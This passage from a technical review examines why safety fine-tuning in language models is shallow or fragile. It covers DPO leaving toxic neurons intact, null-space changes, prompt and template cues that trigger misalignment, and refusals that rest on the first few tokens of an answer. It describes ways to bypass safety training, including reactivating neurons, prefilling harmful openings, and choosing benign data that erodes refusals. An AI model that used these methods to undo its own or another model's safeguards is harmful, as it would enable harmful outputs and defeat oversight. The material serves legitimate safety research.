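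Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that, in the layers just before layer 19, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. This happens because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives slightly negative values for most inputs below zero. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, so their activations are small negative numbers. If an earlier neuron has activation −0.1 and its value vector changes by Δv, its contribution to the stream changes by −0.1Δv. When Δv points against the offset, this contribution therefore shifts in the direction of the offset.

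Gradient descent produces this arrangement automatically. Let d be the direction in which moving the stream would lower the loss fastest. A training step changes the value vector of a neuron with activation m by a small multiple of m·d, so if m is negative, the vector moves against d. The neuron's contribution then changes by m times that amount, a multiple of m²·d, which always points along d. Every neuron with a non-zero activation therefore helps to build the offset. (The optimiser in this experiment also rescales each step, but keeps the sign of each coordinate.)

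### One neuron in numbers

A made-up neuron in two dimensions shows the effect. Its key vector is k = (3, 4) and the residual stream before fine-tuning is x = (0.4, 0.2), so k · x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For z = 2 this probability is 0.977, so the activation is about 1.95.

Fine-tuning adds the offset (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. The stream becomes (0.1, −0.2), so k · x = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the activation is about −0.15. The key and value vectors do not change. Suppose the dot product of the value vector and an insult's output vector is 1. Before fine-tuning, the neuron multiplied the insult's relative probability by e^1.95, or about 7. After fine-tuning, the neuron multiplies it by about 0.86.

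| Stage | x | k · x | Activation | Effect on the insult's relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.4, 0.2) | 2 | 1.95 | × 7.0 |
| After fine-tuning | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | −0.15 | × 0.86 |
| After a partial shift back | (0.28, 0.04) | 1 | 0.84 | × 2.3 |

The last row shows what would happen if later training moved the stream by (0.18, 0.24), undoing three fifths of the offset. The neuron would promote the insult again without the model relearning anything about insults. In this example the offset is about as long as x, but a real residual stream has many more dimensions, so an offset along one direction can leave most of x unchanged.

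The shape of GELU also suggests why such a neuron might stay close to its threshold. The function reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, when k · x is near −0.75, and rises back towards zero as k · x falls further. Beyond that point, lowering k · x no longer makes the insult less likely through this neuron. If training had pushed k · x to −5, a later shift of 1.5 would have had almost no effect. But pushing it that far would not lower the loss, at least when we consider one neuron on its own.

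An offset made of many small aligned changes should survive random disturbance quite well, because random changes largely cancel. But training gradients aren't random. If gradients from later data consistently push the stream back, tiny aligned changes to thousands of neurons can remove the offset in the same way they created it. This is inferred from the mechanism. Lee and colleagues did not train their model further, so their experiments don't show how quickly ordinary fine-tuning would bring the toxicity back.

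### Reactivating the neurons

They tested directly whether the neurons still worked. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, they chose the seven neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe direction and made them easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's. Perplexity barely changed, so the toxic text did not come from a general breakdown of the model.

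The result shows that DPO left intact a mechanism for producing toxic text. It is weaker evidence of how DPO reduced toxicity, because making toxic neurons more active could raise toxicity in almost any model, including one whose toxicity had fallen for other reasons. Yang and colleagues found that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

Lee and colleagues repeated the study on Llama-2-7b, with less complete results.

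| Toxicity score (perplexity) | GPT-2 medium | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 (21.7) | 0.359 (6.10) |
| After DPO | 0.208 (23.34) | 0.138 (6.59) |
| After reactivating toxic neurons | 0.458 (23.30) | 0.217 (6.60) or 0.244 (6.65) |

The two values in the last cell are for two reactivation methods, which restored 36% and 48% of the lost toxicity. Much of DPO's effect on Llama-2 must therefore lie elsewhere or require reactivating more neurons to reverse.

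The toxic neurons in Llama-2 also became less active, but by a different mechanism. These neurons are gated, so their activation is the product of two terms, and both terms fell. Lee and colleagues did not find the GPT-2 pattern, in which earlier value vectors shift against the offset. A possible reason is that the product can have either sign when a gated neuron is nearly inactive, so the shifts have no shared negative sign to give them the same direction. The weights again barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The claim that DPO leaves toxic neurons in place therefore holds for both models, but the source of the offset is explained in detail only for GPT-2.

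In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) support the broader claim with evidence from another task, unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. They used DPO and a second method to suppress ten well-known concepts in each of two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OLMo-7B. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how closely the output scores returned to the original ones, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

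Restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the original neuron activations in just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. Training had therefore left the stored knowledge nearly intact and changed how strongly the neurons activated.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the late feed-forward layers are mainly responsible for the suppression. This can still be consistent with an offset built up across many earlier layers, because a late patch also cancels whatever those layers did. Their follow-up suggests this, since restoring the attention outputs helped bring back the late activations.

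They also found that the more the answers about the target concepts changed, the more the answers to unrelated questions changed. One would expect this from an offset that applies to every input. A safety behaviour has to be more selective, because the model must refuse some requests and answer the rest normally.

### Null spaces and separate clusters

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024), a later paper by some of the wrapper study's researchers, examined this selectivity by comparing supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning on the same artificial task. It found that all three methods make small changes to feed-forward weights, and that these changes act mainly on unsafe inputs. In the paper's terms, the changes send unsafe inputs into a null space.

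The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it turns into zero. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) turns an input (p, q) into (p + 2q, 0). This output is zero exactly when p = −2q, so the null space of W consists of all multiples of (2, −1).

Jain and colleagues use the null space of the transpose of W, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. In this example the transpose has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and its null space consists of the multiples of (0, 1). W's outputs have no component in this direction, since their second number is always 0. In general, the null space of the transpose contains exactly the directions perpendicular to everything W can output.

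Suppose safe inputs reach this layer as (1, 0) and unsafe ones as (0, 1). W turns them into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which lie on the same line. Safety training adds a change ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The output for the safe input is still (1, 0), but the unsafe input now gives (2, 1), which is off the line. Later layers can treat the second number as a signal to refuse. The first number is the same as before, so the original computation is still there.

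#### The artificial task

The main experiments used a transformer the same size as the one in the counting task. Each input had two "task tokens" followed by 15 to 25 "text tokens" from an artificial grammar. Each task token stood for a fixed substitution of one symbol for another, and the model had to apply both substitutions to the text. Jain and colleagues compare the task to a verb such as "design" and the text to its object.

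Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination of its task token and its text, just as "design a cycle" and the history of bombs are harmless topics but "design a bomb" is not. Of the ten task tokens in the safety training, eight were safe and two unsafe with one kind of text, while two were safe and eight unsafe with the other. For unsafe combinations, the model had to output a single "null" token repeatedly, which represented a refusal. After 10,000 steps, all three training methods reached at least 98.6% accuracy on safe inputs and 99.6% on refusals.

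Jain and colleagues examined how the network separated safe inputs from unsafe ones. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each kind and measured which average each new input was closer to. After safety training, the inputs formed two clusters, most clearly in the later layers. DPO and unlearning drove the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did. The unsafe cluster also became narrow. In one DPO run, a single direction accounted for about 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

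ΔW in the last two layers, where the clusters were clearest, had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce.

The second of these findings needs a control because even a random weight change would write mostly in the null space. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions. Jain and colleagues used as their control a model they had trained further on ordinary instructions. Its weight change lay much less in the null space, and that difference is the evidence for the finding.

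They also replaced the weights W with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart and changed behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to attack without harming its answers to safe inputs. This shows that ΔW drives the refusals, and that a refusal can depend on the size of one small weight change. The experiment doesn't show whether later training on harmless data would shrink that change.

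#### Inputs that do not trigger the change

A selective change can also fail when an unsafe request produces only a weak refusal signal. In the example above, an unsafe request that reaches the layer as (1, 0.1) produces (1.2, 0.1). The refusal signal is a tenth of its usual strength, so the model may treat the request as safe.

Jain and colleagues found the same effect with artificial counterparts of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, the model carried out the instruction in 31.5% of cases that combined a safe task with an unsafe one, 97.2% of those that mixed safe and unsafe text, and 96.1% of those that used a task token that had never appeared in the safety training but meant the same as one that had. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the closer its activations were to those of safe inputs, and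 ΔW hardly affected the successful attacks.

This explains how a prompt can override a fine-tuned behaviour. The offset in GPT-2 would instead fail if something moved the residual stream back into the region where the toxic neurons activate.

#### Checks on Llama

To test whether this carries over to real models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short prompts that paired a verb with an object, then used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. Only the chat versions separated safe and unsafe prompts into different clusters. In Llama-2, the difference between the pretrained and chat weights lay largely in the null space. The chat model's activations had also moved further from the original ones for unsafe prompts than for safe prompts, and this gap grew in deeper layers.

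The clusters are good evidence that chat models represent the two kinds of request differently. The evidence about the weights is weaker because Meta did not release a Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training. The weight difference therefore combines the effects of both, and the control that made the null-space result convincing in the small model isn't available. The prompts were also very simple, just a verb and an object, and may separate much more cleanly than the long, ambiguous requests people actually send.

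### Does the penalty for leaving the original model spread the change?

Lee and colleagues noticed that their result differed from that of the wrapper study, which had traced the change to a few neurons or late layers. They conjectured that the results differ because preference training penalises moving away from the original model. In their view, this penalty discourages large changes to any one weight, so the training spreads a small change over many layers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it can make a large local change.

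The penalty is a KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own answers, where π is the model in training and π₀ the original. DPO's loss has no separate KL term, but *Direct Preference Optimization* derived it from an objective that has one, which is why π₀ appears in P and N. The divergence compares the probabilities of answers, not the weights, so a large change to a few weights in a late layer could produce the same divergence as a small change to many. The conjecture therefore needs a further reason why the penalty would favour small changes to many weights, and Lee and colleagues did not test the conjecture.

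In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference methods, including DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers, which fits the distributed offset in GPT-2.

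The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights stayed unchanged, and the training data mattered much more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a preference method that doesn't compare the model with its original version, left 86.5% unchanged.

| Training | Are the data close to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
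|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers | Yes | 91% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on similar data | Yes | 81% |
| DPO without that preparation | No | 7–8% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | No | 7% |

The comparison is rough because the models are different, but the results differ greatly even though the loss is the same. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it already considers likely. That could also apply to the GPT-2 experiment, where the preferred continuations were the model's own, so its weights might have changed very little even without a penalty.

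The learning rate may also explain why many weights stay unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes most of the unchanged weights to rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. A typical update in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003, so a weight of that size rounds back to its old value. Higher learning rates make updates larger, so more weights change.

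Rounding also makes unchanged weights harder to count, because a fixed tolerance is too loose for small weights and too strict for large ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted them with a test adapted to the number format and still found a wide difference. Supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%.

Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, which would by itself keep the weights close to their starting point. But the low rate can't be the whole reason for the difference from wrappers, since the counting models formed wrappers at the same rate. A count of changed weights also doesn't show which ones matter for the behaviour, because supervised fine-tuning could alter nearly every weight slightly while a handful of neurons produced most of the behaviour.

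The artificial safety task is further evidence against the conjecture. Supervised fine-tuning, which makes no reference to the original model, produced the same kind of change there as DPO, but a weaker one. However, Jain and colleagues looked for weight changes mainly in the last two layers, so their comparison can't show whether DPO spreads the change more widely than supervised fine-tuning does. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same pairs at the same learning rate, once with the reference probabilities and once without, and trace the offset in each. For now, data close to the model's own outputs and a low learning rate explain the small size of the change better than the penalty does. It remains unclear why the change was spread over so many layers.

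## Fine-tuned behaviour as tied to its training context

If a fine-tuned behaviour disappears when the prompt is reworded, this may be because the model shows the behaviour only when its context resembles the fine-tuning examples closely enough. Researchers disagree about whether the resemblance that matters is in the task the prompt seems to set, the fixed text around the user's message, or the opening words of the model's answer.

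### Inferring the task

A model trained on many kinds of text has to work out from the prompt which kind it is continuing. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat this as Bayesian inference. In their account the model has a prior probability ρ(T) for each task T, and it also knows how likely any text is under each task. After a prompt D, the probability of task T is

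p(T | D) = p(D | T) ρ(T) / Σ p(D | T′) ρ(T′),

where the sum runs over all tasks T′. The model then predicts the next token with a mixture of the tasks, weighted by these probabilities. Fine-tuning could change the prior, the knowledge of each task, or both. If it changes only the prior, the old behaviour is still available, and enough evidence in the prompt will bring it back.

Suppose a model can answer in prose or in rhyme, and the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of prose. Fine-tuning on rhymed answers changes the odds of prose to 1 to 99 but doesn't change its ability to write in either style. If the prompt then includes examples of prose answers, each four times as likely under the prose task as under the rhyme task, every example multiplies the odds of prose by four.

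| Prose examples in the prompt | Probability of prose before fine-tuning | Probability of prose after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 72% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Fine-tuning divided the odds by 396, so between four and five examples cancel it. If fine-tuning had destroyed the model's knowledge of prose, making prose examples equally likely under both tasks, the odds would stay at 1 to 99 however many examples the prompt contained. How a behaviour returns as examples accumulate can therefore help distinguish a changed prior from lost knowledge.

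Arora and colleagues applied this idea to small transformers trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources. They fine-tuned each model on one source, then measured how well it picked up the other four from examples in the prompt. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted prior but not the fitted knowledge of each source. DPO, by contrast, lowered the probability of correct continuations for every source, including the favoured one. Knowledge began to change after about the same amount of fine-tuning data in all the models, but the prior shifted more slowly in the larger ones. The account in which only the prior changes therefore fits the smallest models best, and even the largest model had only 114 million parameters.

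Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on natural text. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but the probability of those behaviours still rose to a plateau as the prompt supplied more evidence for them. Arora and colleagues infer that instruction tuning changed the prior and left the model's knowledge of the behaviours in place. This inference rests on curves fitted to the model's outputs, and a logistic curve with no prior fits about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with one to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 for the logistic curve. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

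Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the formula to a harder test, by changing the prior and the evidence separately. On a log scale, the odds after the prompt are a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio.

They changed the prior in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They changed the evidence by putting up to 128 examples of a persona's answers in the prompt. Their version counts each additional example somewhat less than the one before. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. Because the two effects add up, a small change in either can flip the behaviour when the odds are near even.

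That result supports the arithmetic, but Bigelow and colleagues steered the model rather than fine-tuning it. The result still suggests a link with the nearly constant offset that DPO produced in GPT-2. Such an offset could act as a change of prior, which a prompt with enough contrary evidence would outweigh. None of these studies tested that directly.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

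If behaviour depends on an inferred context, a narrowly trained behaviour should appear mostly in prompts that look like its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the evidence goes beyond small open models. They fine-tuned both on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, either alone or with a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

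The system prompt contained no harmful instructions and only made the questions look more like the coding tasks used in training. Without it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. With it, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the examples and 25.0% when it made up 90%. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1% without the system prompt and reached 31.2% and 43.3% with it.

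The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data were all recipes, and only fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

These results fit task inference, but a prompt that resembles the training context only superficially can also trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler. When a system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, they did so at substantial rates, though the rates for such prompts varied widely between training runs. Models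 that had inferred their task from the meaning of the instruction should have done the reverse, so these models seem to have responded to the words the prompts shared.

### The chat template as a cue

Chat models receive each message inside a template, which is fixed text with special markers that show where the message begins and ends. A system prompt often comes before the message. When every fine-tuning example uses the same template, the model can tie the new behaviour to that template, because no example shows the behaviour without it.

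In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this by further training Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data, school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a separate model with each of several templates, then tested every model with every template on 400 harmful requests. The minimal template had only the markers around the user's message. Another added the standard wording of the Alpaca dataset, and a third added a system prompt that told the model to answer safely. The table shows the unsafe-answer rates.

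| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with minimal template | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0% |
| Minimal | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Under each test template, the model trained with that same template lost the most safety. The improvement in mathematics carried over much better across templates. With the safety prompt at test time, accuracy was 33.5% after training with that prompt and 30.0% after training with the minimal template, up from 6.5% before fine-tuning.

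But the match between templates explains only part of the damage. Training with the minimal template raised the rate from 4.75% to 20.50% on prompts with Alpaca wording, which was absent from those training examples. The low rates in the last column have a second possible cause, since the safety prompt is itself an instruction to refuse. A model fine-tuned on thousands of mathematics problems with that instruction may have learned to disregard it. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the pattern only partly. Under the minimal template, the version trained with it was the safest of the three fine-tuned versions, at 22.75%. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the mechanism well.

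No single marker seems to be responsible either. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined models that had learned from another model's outputs, and removed parts of the template at test time. This changed how much safety the models had lost. The effect varied by model, but no single component accounted for the whole loss.

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), linear probes separated harmful from harmless conversations far more clearly at the markers that open the assistant's turn than at the last word of the answer so far. The model apparently gathers information about the whole conversation at those markers, which might be one reason template markers matter so much. The probe results don't show whether refusals depend on that information.

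### The first few words of the answer

A model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so its own answer is also part of its context. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how answers begin. The paper follows up a 2023 fine-tuning study by some of the same researchers and uses the same 330 harmful requests.

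Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the pretrained model continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had already learned in pretraining to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model start one.

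On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the chat and pretrained models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, as measured by KL divergence. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product, π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁). Pushing the first factor close to zero makes the whole product small, even if the second factor never changes. But when the protection lies mainly in the first factor, anything that gets the answer past its opening removes most of it. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given the first 40, in 57.0%.

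This cue takes effect later than the ones in the prompt. In the artificial safety task, attacks succeeded when the model failed to detect that an input was unsafe. Here the model may detect that the request is unsafe but continue because it has already begun to answer.

How deeply fine-tuning changes a model depends on the training method and data. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 harmful requests paired with answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The rate of harmful answers after five harmful tokens dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, averaged over three models.

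### Why later positions learn less

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the shallowness to the structure of the training loss. A model learns from every token of an example answer, but an early token also serves as context for all the later ones, so the weights that process it receive gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term, and its gradient passes through a longer context. On this account, safety training is incomplete because it changes the opening of an answer thoroughly, but the training signal is too weak to do the same for later tokens.

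Bach and colleagues looked for the undertrained places by finding base-favoured tokens, which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. When they penalised these tokens during generation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe answers after a forced harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

This large effect does not establish the cause they propose. The penalty exaggerates every difference between the chat model and the pretrained one, at every position, so the effect shows that the difference points towards refusal even late in an answer, but it does little to explain why training left the difference small. The counts also fit the theory poorly. There were about 45 base-favoured tokens at the start of harmful answers and 35 after position 15, so the supposed sign of incomplete learning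 was most common where learning had been strongest. Bach and colleagues attribute this to competition between old and new preferences at the start. The two models they compared also came from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, which may account for some of the tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. The gradient is therefore 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05, but only 0.05 for one with probability 0.95. If the model gives the opening of a refusal low probability and the remainder high probability, nearly all the learning happens at the opening.

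Their proof assumes that the probabilities of later tokens come close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. A token with that probability still gives about half the largest possible gradient, so the real effect must be milder than the theorem suggests. Still, the retraining experiment supports this account over one based on position alone. The pretrained model assigns a low probability to a refusal that follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and training on such examples readily changed the later positions. That change should have been much harder to make if distance from the start were the main obstacle.

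### What happens under unrelated later training

These accounts explain why prompts can override a behaviour better than they explain why unrelated training undoes it. If fine-tuning shifts a prior over tasks, training on mathematics should make the model expect more mathematics, but it should not change the odds of refusing a harmful request, which looks nothing like a mathematics problem. The account works only if the model treats each solved problem as an instance of a broader task, such as answering whatever the user asks. That is plausible, and it would explain why Lyu and colleagues saw the most damage when testing with the prompt template used in the mathematics training, but it is an extra assumption about how the model generalises.

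If the first-words account is right, harmless examples should do their damage at the opening of an answer, because they teach the model to begin by answering, and protecting the opening should prevent that damage. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the loss so that the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability rises above its value in the original chat model. They made this restraint strong for the first five tokens of each answer and weak for the rest. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows.

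| Later training data | Unsafe-answer rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the first tokens protected | Task score, ordinary and protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 and 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 and 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 and 37.4 |

The models learned the new tasks almost as well, and most of the loss of safety disappeared. This is good causal evidence, at least for Llama-2, that fine-tuning reduces safety by changing the opening tokens of the response. Gemma-1.1-7B lost very little safety in ordinary fine-tuning on these datasets, so there was little loss to prevent.

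The evidence suggests that tying a behaviour to a cue in the prompt gives it little protection from later training that never contains the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions. They also fell to 0.41% under a system prompt that resembled the coding data, even though the chat examples did not include that cue. That rate was still about ten times the rate without the cue, so some dependence on context survived.

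Performance can also collapse when no cue has changed. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on the same kind of questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The task and format were the same, so a model that depended only on those cues should have kept answering correctly.

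The model still had the facts, because when Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even at the end of the new training, it answered 96% of them after this retraining. They conclude that the early steps of the new training disrupted "task alignment", their term for the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this alignment, too, is only a few tokens deep. Zheng and colleagues measured the collapse on the first token of each answer, which may be relevant. But they restored the answers by training the model, and did not show that a better prompt could have done so.

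*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) shows how new facts can hide old ones in this way. In its simplest model, the subject of fact i is a vector √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ, where μ is common to all subjects, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much they share. Learning new facts moves the internal representation of every old fact at a rate of roughly −α δ̄, where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their error gradients point in similar directions, so δ̄ is large and all the old representations shift together. The model then favours the new answers over the correct answers to old facts whose answers lie elsewhere in the vocabulary, although the differences between the old facts' representations are almost unchanged.

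Recall of those old facts later partly recovered without further training on them. The network rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Recalling the new facts eventually requires that part too, so training removes the shift. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in recall. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

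The factor α may connect this with the evidence on templates. If prompts with the same wording share more of their representation, new training should disturb them more than prompts worded differently, though Palit and colleagues varied the overlap between facts, not the wording. Their experiments also show that cues can't explain all of the forgetting. Alongside the common shift, small changes specific to each fact accumulated and permanently eroded the old facts. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall declined slowly and steadily rather than collapsing suddenly, and undoing a common shift could not restore it.

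## Later training as damage to a sensitive link in the last layers

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals through gradient conflict, where the updates push against the weights that produce refusals. Guo and colleagues argue that refusals can also weaken without this conflict, because they depend on a sensitive link near the network's output that small updates can break.

### Gradient conflict

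A training step changes the weights by δ = −ηg′, where g′ is the gradient of the loss on the new data and η is the learning rate. Let g be the gradient of the old behaviour's loss, such as the loss on refusals. The step changes that loss by about g · δ = −η g · g′. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, g · g′ is negative and the old loss rises, so the model gets worse at refusing as it learns the new data.

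In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used this idea to find which harmless examples do the most damage. They ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly by whether their gradients looked more like those of harmful answers or those of safe ones. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples gave an unsafe-answer rate of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 3.8% for the 100 lowest-ranked. So the direction of the updates matters a great deal on Alpaca. The ranking worked less well on Dolly, where the lowest-ranked examples gave 17.5%, about twice the rate for random ones.

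The size of the updates seems to matter too. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked harmless examples mainly by the size of their gradients, without comparing them with the gradients of refusals. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the same Llama model averaged 3.47 after training on their selection from Alpaca and 1.13 after training on random examples. An early version of the ranking favoured very short answers. Guan and colleagues suggest that these do damage because they mostly change the first few tokens, on which refusals depend.

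The damage also depends on how far the weights have already moved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a model on harmful answers to find "danger" directions in weight space. They then used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and tracked the weights' movement along these directions. The weights drifted steadily towards danger. Over the first 6 units of drift, a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. It then dropped below 1.0, even though the drift had slowed.

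The late collapse suggests that early drift did little damage and that the model then reached a steep region. If the damage depended only on a fixed gradient, equal movements would do equal damage. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes abilities such as safety and coding as small basins inside a larger basin of basic ability. A model could leave the safety basin and still be well inside the larger one.

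### Damage without conflict

A better approximation of the change in the old behaviour's loss L includes a second term:

ΔL ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The second term is large when the update goes in a direction where the loss curves steeply upwards.

Suppose a behaviour depends on two weights, a and b, with loss L = 10b², and training has brought both weights to zero. The gradient g is zero there, so g · δ = 0 for every update δ, and no update conflicts with the behaviour to first order. An update of (0.3, 0) leaves the loss at zero. But the second derivative of the loss in b, an entry of the Hessian H, is 20, so an update of (0, 0.3) raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.3² = 0.9. Doubling that update quadruples the damage, to 3.6. If the loss were b² instead of 10b², the update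 of 0.3 would raise it by only 0.09. Adding a slope along a to L would not change the damage from an update in b, because the slope is perpendicular to the update.

When a model has learned a behaviour well, its weights should be near a minimum of the loss for that behaviour, where g is small and the curvature term dominates. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) credits Mirzadeh and colleagues with first proposing, in 2020, that curvature plays a crucial role in forgetting. It also found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting across networks of different sizes.

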